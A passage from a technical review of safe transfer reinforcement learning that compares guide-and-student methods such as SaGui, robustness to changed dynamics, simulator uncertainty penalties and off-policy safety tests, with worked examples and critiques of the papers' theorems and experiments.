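|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian and CPO from scratch | Over budget at first, and never safe in the dynamic layout | Safe in the two simpler layouts at best |
| The same, pre-trained | No safer than from scratch | No clear improvement, except CPO in the static layout |
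| EGPO | Within budget throughout | Failed to become safe |
| SaGui, linear decay | Over budget in the semi-dynamic and dynamic layouts | Worse than with control switching, especially in those two layouts |
| SaGui, control switching | Within budget throughout | Safe and high-performing in all three |

SaGui with control switching achieved the largest possible safety jump-start because its average cost started below the budget. In the dynamic layout, Δ time to safety has no finite value because the agents trained from scratch never became safe.

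The two methods that stayed within budget throughout were also the two in which a trained policy took over after the first cost. This suggests that the takeover rule was mainly what kept training safe. Pre-training alone didn't protect the robot, because the policy could still change under the new reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that a trained agent has difficulty generalising to a new reward. This was clearest for pre-trained SAC-Lagrangian, whose initial estimates of Q^r were for the old reward.

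"Within budget" here means on average over ten seeds, so individual seeds and episodes may have exceeded the budget. The claim also became stronger between versions. Yang and colleagues wrote in the 2022 introduction that the method "almost completely prevents" violations, while the 2023 summary says that it doesn't violate the constraints.

The plotted costs are probably undiscounted, because the scale for the static layout reaches 300 and the discounted maximum is 100. If so, the comparison is stricter than the theory requires, since an undiscounted total is never smaller than the discounted one.

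### What each part contributes

Yang and colleagues also changed one part of SaGui at a time, and compared how the students learned in the static layout.

| Change | Safety during training | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| Guide trained without the displacement reward | Safe | Needed more steps to reach a high return |
| Fixed weight for the pull | Unaffected | Learned more slowly |
| Weight for the pull that decreases on a schedule | Unaffected | Learned more slowly |
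| Only the guide acts | Safe | Did not learn a safe optimal policy |
| Only the student acts | Over budget early on | Became safe in the end |

When only the guide acted, its cost in the target task stayed within budget. This is the most direct test of the transfer theorem in these experiments, though it covers only one layout with a single hazard. The student failed under this rule. The guide moves around without heading for the goal, so its runs provide little evidence about what would happen if the student chose its own actions.

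When only the student acted, it was still encouraged to imitate the safe guide, but the guide did not take over. The student exceeded its safety budget at the start, so this encouragement wasn't enough to make its first attempts safe.

None of these variants removes the pull. Yang and colleagues attribute the final student's safety to it because EGPO lacks it and EGPO's student failed. But EGPO also uses a different expert and learns from that expert differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the pull's effect. All of the variants ran in the layout with a fixed goal and hazard, where a student can succeed by memorising their positions. The weight of the pull might matter more for safety when the hazards move.

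### What the experiments leave open

Yang and colleagues chose φ by hand, and in every experiment it removed only the goal lidar. They never removed an input that affects safety, such as the load in the braking example, or compared a sound map with an unsound one. The results therefore show that a guide can work well when φ discards a signal with little effect on safety, but not how quickly safety deteriorates when φ discards one that matters, or whether anyone would notice before the robot exceeded its budget. The laboratory also had the same physics as the target, a condition that later work on guides trained under disturbance relaxes.

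The reported figures leave out the guide's own training. Yang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because unsafe steps in the laboratory are harmless and one guide can serve many students. That argument is fair for safety, but whether the method is efficient depends on the number of tasks. If training the guide takes a million steps and saves each student 250,000, the method breaks even at the fourth task. The experiments trained students for one target task in each layout, so they don't test this reuse.

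After each round of training, Yang and colleagues also ran 100 episodes to test the student's policy without the guide's protection. This adds up to 5,000 test episodes in the static layout and 15,000 in the dynamic one, and the training curves don't include their safety costs. These tests are harmless in a simulator, but in a real warehouse the early ones would expose people to the untrained student that the guide was supposed to keep in check. An operator would have to judge the student from the training episodes instead, for example by how often it finishes one without triggering a switch.

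### A later version with an adjustable threshold

In 2026, *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, which Yang co-authored, applied a similar design to lane changes on a simulated highway. It keeps the displacement reward, the pull weighted by β, and the takeover that lasts until the episode ends. The cost is now a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the time gap to another vehicle shrinks further below 1.2 seconds. The guide takes over when this cost exceeds a threshold τ, rather than at the first positive cost.

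The threshold τ automatically rises, giving the student more freedom, when the guide has recently controlled less than a chosen share of the steps, and falls when the guide has controlled more. Among the four shares tested, 5% gave the highest reward. The table shows results in medium traffic.

| Policy | Average cost | Crash rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone | 0.25 | 1% | 30.37 |
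| Untrained student | 1.96 | 75% | 16.29 |
| EGPO | 0.60 | 3% | 44.55 |
| Student, fixed takeover rule | 0.28 | 6% | 46.99 |
| Student, adjustable threshold | 0.11 | 1% | 47.34 |

The student with the fixed rule still has the pull and the sample weighting, so it closely resembles SaGui, though the comparison doesn't include SaGui by name. Removing the pull from this version raised its average cost from 0.28 to 0.44 and its crash rate from 6% to 21%. This comparison, which the 2023 experiments lacked, supports the claim that the pull makes the student safer. Removing the pull had a smaller effect with the adjustable threshold, raising the cost from 0.11 to 0.19 and the crash rate from 1% to 2%.

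The new rule weakens the worst-case guarantee, because the student can now incur a cost of up to τ at every step without triggering a switch. By the same argument as before, and under the same assumption about the guide, the expected discounted cost of an episode is at most the larger of

τ/(1 − γ) and 1 + γd

With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.05 allows a cost of 5 without any takeover, and a threshold of 0.2 allows 20. The 2026 paper gives no formal guarantee that the cost stays within a budget. Its theorem bounds only the difference between the combined policy's return and the guide's.

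## Transfer when the dynamics differ, 2022 to 2026

The transfer theorem assumes that the source task matches the target in everything that affects safety. Real machines rarely meet this condition. Wheels wear down, floors get wet, and a simulator's value for friction is only an estimate. Removing inputs can't fix such a mismatch, because the mismatch affects what happens after an action, not what the robot observes before it. In 2025, Zubia and colleagues extended the theorem to target tasks whose dynamics aren't known exactly.

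### A set of possible targets

Their framework replaces the target task's transition probabilities with a set U of candidates, called the uncertainty set. If the robot's mass could be anything from half to one and a half times its laboratory value, U has one member for each possible mass. The policy has to be safe under every member of U.

The theorem still assumes that both tasks have the same actions and that φ is Q^c-irrelevant for the target. It also assumes that U is bounded, meaning that any two members differ by at most some fixed amount, and that U stays bounded after φ merges states. If d_source ≤ d_target, there is a distance δ such that any policy that stays safe under every change of at most δ to the source's transition probabilities is also safe, once lifted, in every target in U.

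The proof has four steps:

1. Take any member P of U and average it over the blocks of φ, which gives abstract transition probabilities P̄.
2. Measure the distance from P̄ to the source's transition probabilities, and let δ be the largest such distance over all of U. It is finite because U is bounded.
3. The policy is safe under everything within δ of the source, so it is safe under P̄.
4. By the earlier lemma, the lifted policy has the same cost-return in the target as the source policy has in the abstract task. That cost-return is at most d_source, and so at most d_target.

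If U has a single member and δ is 0, this reduces to the original theorem, with a source whose dynamics match the target's.

### How large δ has to be

The theorem establishes that a large enough δ exists but doesn't give its value. Nobody can compute it while training the guide, because that would require knowing U. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that a safe policy may not exist if δ is too large. They suggest searching for the largest δ at which one exists, or accepting a policy that is merely cautious.

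The premise can also require much more than safety in every target. In the toy case with the short and long routes, suppose the chance of sliding into the hazard is 0.3 in the laboratory and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 at work. The furthest target is then 0.4 away in L1 distance, so δ = 0.4. With a budget of 2, the policy that always goes long is safe from every state in all these targets, since its highest cost-return is the 1.82 from inside the hazard. But some transition probabilities within 0.4 of the laboratory's do not occur in any target. In one such case, the robot stays in the hazard with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the cost-return from there is 1 / (1 − 0.63) = 2.70, which exceeds the budget. The policy therefore fails the theorem's premise, though it would be safe at work.

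The theorem doesn't specify which distance to use, and the choice matters even more for a simulated robot. With L1 distance, no two sets of transition probabilities are more than 2 apart, so every uncertainty set is bounded and a suitable δ always exists. But physics simulators are mostly deterministic. A slightly heavier robot ends each step in a slightly different place, so all of the probability moves to a different next state and the distance is already 2. An uncertainty set that large contains all possible dynamics, including some where no policy is safe because every action leads into a hazard and keeps the robot there.

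The side-by-side bound from the earlier work on approximate abstraction allows only a small L1 distance between the dynamics. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 and a budget of 5, a policy that never incurs a cost in the laboratory is guaranteed to stay within budget only up to δ = 0.0011, or about one step in 1,900 going to the wrong place. The Wasserstein distance suits this problem better because it accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. If a robot lands two centimetres from where the simulator predicted, the distance is only 0.02 when measured in metres.

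### Two premises the theorem leaves out

The third step of the proof uses the source's cost function, but the lemma in the fourth step uses the target's costs averaged over each block. The appendix defines those averages, but the theorem doesn't require the source's costs to equal them. The glass-free copy of the warehouse is also a counterexample to this theorem. Glass doesn't affect movement, so δ is 0, but the policy that always goes left is still unsafe in the warehouse. As with the original theorem, it isn't a problem if the source's costs are too high.

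The other gap concerns φ, because Q^c-irrelevance is defined for one set of transition probabilities. With an uncertainty set, it has to hold for each member. In the braking example, discarding the load reading may be sound on a wet floor, where wheel grip limits the braking, but unsound on a dry floor, where the brakes limit it. If U includes both floors, φ has to keep the load reading.

### Disturbing the guide's actions

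Zubia and colleagues can't train against the real U, so they make the guide's task harder in general ways and hope that the resulting policy tolerates whatever it meets. They tried three ways, each with a strength α:

- **Entropy:** the guide earns an extra reward of α log(1/π(a | s)), which favours random behaviour.
- **Random noise:** the robot executes (1 − α) times the guide's action plus α times a random one.
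- **Adversarial actions:** the same blend, but a second policy chooses the disturbance and learns to make the cost as high as possible.

Disturbing a robot's actions can imitate some changes in physics. At full throttle, a robot with 1.5 times the mass accelerates two thirds as fast, ignoring friction. With α = 0.29, a disturbance of −0.15 has the same effect, since 0.71 × 1 − 0.29 × 0.15 = 0.67. But a robot with half the mass would accelerate twice as fast, and no blend of actions between −1 and 1 can imitate that at full throttle. Earlier work shows that a larger α makes a policy safe for a larger δ, but Zubia and colleagues say that a formula connecting the two exists only in special cases, so they tested a range of values.

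### Worst-case costs with changed mass and friction

The tests used three Safety-Gymnasium layouts. One has a single hazard in the centre, another has five hazards that move between epochs, and the last has eight hazards and eight vases that move. Zubia and colleagues ran each guide in its own source task under 64 combinations of mass and friction, using eight values of each from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. The table gives each method's cost in the worst combination, at the strength that worked best for that method.

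| Layout | Budget | No disturbance | Random noise | Adversarial | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 2.3 | 38.5 | 147.4 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 91.3 | 211.4 | 551.1 |
| Eight hazards | 25 | 536.9 | 89.7 | 166.4 | 877.6 |

Of the 36 guides trained with random or adversarial disturbances, 27 had a lower worst-case cost than the undisturbed guide for the same layout, which supports the general claim that disturbance helps. But only two guides stayed within budget in the worst case, both trained with random noise in the one-hazard layout. With five or eight hazards, every guide was over budget even on average across the 64 combinations.

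As in the SaGui experiments, these totals are probably undiscounted, which makes the test stricter than the theory requires. A cost of 91.3 spread evenly over 1,000 steps would have a discounted value of about 9 at γ = 0.99.

More disturbance didn't reliably improve safety. In the one-hazard layout, the worst-case cost with random noise was 780.8 at α = 0.17, 2.3 at 0.23 and 134.5 at 0.35. With eight hazards, four of the six noise-trained guides did worse than the undisturbed one. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained only one batch of guides, which is too few to compare values of α. The entropy results include a guide whose α is listed as 0.0 (perhaps the smallest value tried, 0.00001, rounded down). It should behave much like the undisturbed guide, but its worst-case cost with one hazard was 147.4, compared with 805.1 for the undisturbed guide, which suggests that luck had a large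 effect on the results. Entropy weights of 0.1 and above failed altogether, because the guide became too random to learn a proper policy.

### A guide that is safe but teaches little

A policy that does nothing is safe at any mass or friction, provided that the robot starts at rest outside a hazard. Zubia and colleagues use this example to show that robustness alone doesn't make a policy a good guide, because a student learns nothing from a robot that stands still. Such a guide is also dangerous if it takes over while the robot is inside a hazard, because the robot then stays there and every remaining step has a cost.

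For this reason, they also measured what happened once a student joined the guide. They redefined the safety jump-start as the percentage change in first-epoch cost compared with learning from scratch, counting any cost below the budget as equal to the budget. A value near −100% means transfer removed almost all of the excess cost, while a positive value means the student would have been safer without the guide.

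In the worst combination of mass and friction, students with stochastic policies had a first-epoch cost 19% to 264% higher than when learning from scratch, for every guide reported and in all three layouts. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that picking the worst of 64 noisy measurements exaggerates this increase. Averaged over all combinations, nearly all guides lowered the cost, with changes ranging from −64% to +16%. For students with deterministic policies, the average change was between −72% and −92%. These students learned with heavy action noise, which probably raised the cost of learning from scratch, so the percentages for the two kinds of student are hard to compare.

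Robustness in the laboratory predicted little about these results. With one hazard, the guide trained at α = 0.29 had a worst-case cost of 3.2, and the one trained at 0.06 had 843.2. But their worst-case jump-starts with random students were +195% and +180%. One possible reason is that the guide controls the robot from the start in the laboratory test, so it rarely has to recover from another policy's mistake.

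The most encouraging result comes from a full training run with five hazards, 1.5 times the normal mass and half the normal friction. The target task also added the goal lidar, so the test combined a missing input with changed physics. With a noise-trained guide (α = 0.29), the student's jump-start was close to −100%, so training was safe almost from the first step. The student also began with a higher return than one whose guide had trained without disturbance. However, the test compared only one guide of each kind, and the noise-trained guide had one of the two lowest worst-case costs in that layout. Choosing a guide by its worst-case cost requires knowing the range of masses and frictions, and an engineer who knew that range could have varied the mass and friction during training instead of disturbing the actions.

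(The printed rule for switching control also changed between versions. Zubia, Simão and Jansen, in *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*, an earlier version of the paper, give the student control again as soon as the current cost is zero. In the 2025 version, the guide keeps control for the rest of the episode.)

### Charging for uncertainty in the simulator

Varying the simulator's physics during training is the standard method in robotics, where its name is domain randomization. It usually keeps only the average cost over the simulated worlds within budget, so the cost in the real one may be higher. *SPiDR* adds a charge for actions whose outcome the simulator can't predict well. Its starting point is a bound on the real cost-return:

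real cost-return ≤ average simulated cost-return + [γ L / (1 − γ)] × average W

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the states the policy visits in simulation. L limits how fast the policy's real cost-return changes between nearby states. Suppose the simulator is wrong by 0.01 metres per step, the cost-return changes by at most 2 per metre, and γ = 0.99. The second term is then 99 × 2 × 0.01 = 1.98, so a policy needs a simulated cost-return of at most 3.02 to meet a budget of 5 in reality.

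(The printed algorithm charges the whole of γLW/(1 − γ) at every step. In this example that adds up to a discounted 198, a hundred times what the bound calls for. A charge of γLW per step would be enough. The error is on the safe side, and the practical version sets the size of the charge by experiment anyway.)

W can't be measured without the real robot, so SPiDR instead predicts the next state with several simulators that have different settings and penalizes the variance of the predictions. In a test with a four-legged robot, this variance rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over. The paper reports that policies trained this way met their constraints on two real robots without any training on them, while policies trained with ordinary domain randomization often didn't.

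The substitute fails when all the simulators share the same error. If every simulated robot weighs between 9 and 11 kg, the simulators will predict nearly the same braking distance, and the penalty will be small. A real robot carrying 10 kg of cargo will still overshoot. The guarantee assumes a limited mismatch and a large enough multiplier on the variance, and tests in the simulators alone cannot confirm either assumption.

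SPiDR also assumes that the simulator and the real robot have the same states, so it doesn't handle extra inputs by itself. It can, however, be combined with the abstraction φ. If φ is cost-model-irrelevant for the real task, applying φ to that task gives a smaller CMDP in which each policy has the same cost-return as its lifted version in the real task. SPiDR's bound can then compare the simulator with this smaller CMDP, so it includes errors in predicting the safety readings but not the goal readings. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

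A robot can also learn about the real physics as it works. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives the policy an extra input, a list of numbers that describes the dynamics and is estimated from real samples. The real cost is at most d + L_c ε, where d is the cost budget used in training, ε is the expected error of the estimate, and L_c limits how fast the cost changes with the estimate. With L_c = 10 and an error of 0.1, a policy trained for a budget of 5 has a real cost of at most 6. In the braking example, such a robot might estimate its load from how it responds to the throttle, without a load sensor. But the bound is weakest during the first samples, when the robot has not yet estimated its load.

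### Describing a new goal without a new input

*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the mismatch in inputs by expressing each task as a set of weights. All tasks share the same states, actions, dynamics and list of features of each step. A task's reward and cost are each a weighted sum of these features.

A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Suppose the features record reaching shelf A, reaching shelf B and touching a hazard, and a policy's totals are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. If a task gives a reward of 10 for reaching A, the policy's return is 8. If the next task gives a reward of 10 for reaching B, its return is 1. Its cost-return is 0.3 in both tasks. One multiplication per feature is enough to evaluate an old policy in a new task, without running it.

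To act in the new task, the robot considers all its old policies and takes the action with the highest value of Q^r − λQ^c under any of them. (Feng and colleagues write the constraint as a minimum on time spent safely, which is equivalent.) The multiplier λ plays the same part as the safety multiplier in SaGui. Their method estimates it from the old policies alone, by raising λ when the best-scoring one is over budget and lowering it when there is room to spare. (The printed update compares the reward with the safety threshold, where the derivation calls for the safety value.)

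Their main theorem limits how far this policy's score can fall below the best possible score. The limit grows with the differences in reward and cost between the tasks, and with the error in λ. But the score combines reward and cost, so a good score doesn't imply a safe policy. In the toy case with a budget of 0.25, going short and going long score the same at the right multiplier. The method picks a single action in each state, so it can't choose randomly between them. If it goes short, it gets the best possible score, but its cost-return is nearly twice the budget. Feng and colleagues leave random policies with a similar guarantee as an open problem.

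In experiments with a four-room grid, a two-jointed arm and a Safety Gym robot, the method generally had the fewest failures among the transfer methods compared. In the four-room grid, fixing λ at 0 or 1 led to more failures than estimating it. Some failures remained because the robots still explored while learning.

For the laboratory robot, the hard part of using this method would be choosing the features. They must already describe every goal the robot may later receive, but a laboratory without goals gives no reason to include those features. The stored totals would also be wrong if mass or friction changed.

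### Adding an estimate of danger to the input

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, add information to the policy's input, whereas φ removes it. They train a network to predict how many steps remain before the robot next incurs a cost, and append its output, a probability for each range of steps. In the Safety Gym tasks, the prediction covers the next 80 steps in groups of four, which adds 20 numbers to the input. The training data come from many past policies, so that the prediction reflects the state more than any one policy's behavior.

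The purpose is to keep early accidents from making the agent overly cautious everywhere. In the goal task, adding the prediction to CPO raised the final return from 6.25 to 11.63 and lowered the cost during training from 16.1 to 14.9 per 1,000 steps. The average training cost still exceeded the limit of 10 per episode.

Mani and colleagues also transferred the network between tasks, training it on a task where the robot presses buttons and reusing it in the goal task. With the network frozen, the new policy learned faster and met its constraint sooner than without transfer. A network trained from scratch on the goal task gave better final results, because costs occur in different places in the two tasks, but further training of the transferred network closed that gap. These results are empirical and have no formal guarantee.

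The two tasks had different lidar rings, but the network needed inputs of one size, so Mani and colleagues replaced the separate rings with one that gives the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction. This is also an abstraction, though they don't analyse it as one, and it can hide hazards. If a goal stands in front of a hazard, the ring shows only the goal, just as it would if the floor were clear. A policy that drives towards the goal may therefore have different cost-returns from two states that it can't tell apart. Separate rings with the goal's ring removed would have kept the hazard visible.

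Mani and colleagues point out that the network can miss a hazard that is already unavoidable. A robot at the entrance to a long one-way passage with a hazard at the end can no longer avoid it, but the network labels the robot's state safe because the hazard is more steps away than the network predicts.

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), the benefit of adding these representations depended on the learning algorithm when tested on recordings of real traffic. They raised one algorithm's reward by 58.9% and its cost by 6%. With CPO, they lowered both the cost and the success rate on the two data sets tested.

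### Keeping the old task safe

An ordinary policy update can undo safe behaviour that took a long time to learn. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, prevent this by restricting the network's parameters. Their method has three stages:

1. An engineer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The program lists every state that has an unsafe action, along with its safe actions.
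2. Starting from a safe policy, the program finds a range for each parameter, such that any network with all its parameters in range prefers a safe action in every listed state. It checks this by computing bounds on the network's outputs over the whole range.
3. The policy then trains on the new task. After each update, the program moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

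The check in the second stage uses an inequality. Suppose a state has three safe actions whose combined probability is above 0.75. The most likely of them has a probability above 0.25, and any unsafe action has a probability below 0.25, so the robot's top choice is safe. This argument applies only to robots that always take their top choice.

The method kept the policy safe on the old task in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, where the agent must avoid holes in the ice, ordinary retraining on a lake with different holes left only 10% of runs on the old lake safe. Penalising changes to important parameters raised this to 60%, and using the restricted ranges raised it to 100%. All three methods solved the new lake perfectly. In the other world, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, all methods kept their runs on the old task safe, but only the restricted policy chose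 a safe action in every listed state.

The guarantee covers only the old lake. If the new lake has a hole where the old one had solid ice, the agent could step into it without violating the guarantee. A robot that moves from the laboratory to work needs the guarantee at work, since accidents in the laboratory harm nobody.

Anisimov and colleagues also require both tasks to have the same finite set of states and actions. A variant could remove both obstacles in a task with a finite list of readings. A network for the full input [x_c, x_r] can copy the laboratory policy exactly if its weights for the goal readings start at zero. If the danger of an action depends only on x_c, the engineer's rule can label every combination of hazard and goal readings, and the program can search for safe ranges that cover them all. Any student trained within those ranges would be safe in the target if the rule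 is correct there. This variant is untested, and the list of states would be far too long with real lidar.

### Testing the student on the guide's runs

All these methods assess a policy's safety before anyone has data on how it behaves in the target. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses data from the target to assess a policy trained in simulation, without running that policy there. The data come from runs in which a policy already known to be safe controls the robot.

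The calculation weights each run by the candidate's probability of producing it divided by the safe policy's. In the toy case, suppose the safe policy takes each route half the time and the candidate would take the short route nine times out of ten. A short run then has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a long run has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Short runs have an average cost of 0.49 and make up half of the data, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.49 = 0.44. This is the candidate's true cost-return, calculated without ever running the candidate on the robot.

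The method uses these weighted costs to compute an upper limit on the candidate's cost-return that holds with a chosen probability, however often someone checks it. The candidate takes over once the budget covers this limit plus a small allowance for costs after the end of each recorded run. The method divides one overall failure probability among the tests so that it covers an endless series of candidates. In the simplest scheme, the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. With an overall probability of 5%, the first test has at most a 2.5% chance of approving an unsafe candidate, and the second at most 0.83%.

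The guarantee holds however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass. The guarantee requires an initial safe policy, candidates that haven't learned from the runs used to test them, and a known limit on the weights, which is the hardest condition to meet. If each action in a 100-step run is only 10% more likely under the candidate than under the safe policy, the run's weight is about 13,800. The method caps weights at a fixed maximum, and if any weight is capped, the estimate of the cost may be too low. Tangri and Calliess therefore recommend training candidates to stay close to the current policy.

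A transferred guide could be that first safe policy, with the student as the candidate. The weights depend only on the probabilities of the actions taken, π_student(a | s) / π_guide(a | φ(s)), so the student can observe the goal even though the guide doesn't. The test would also catch a faulty φ or a wrong friction value in the student's training, because the runs come from the real target. Nobody has reported trying this. The guide wanders without a destination, so a student that heads straight for the goal would soon have extreme weights. The student would have to replace the guide in small steps, with a new test before each one.
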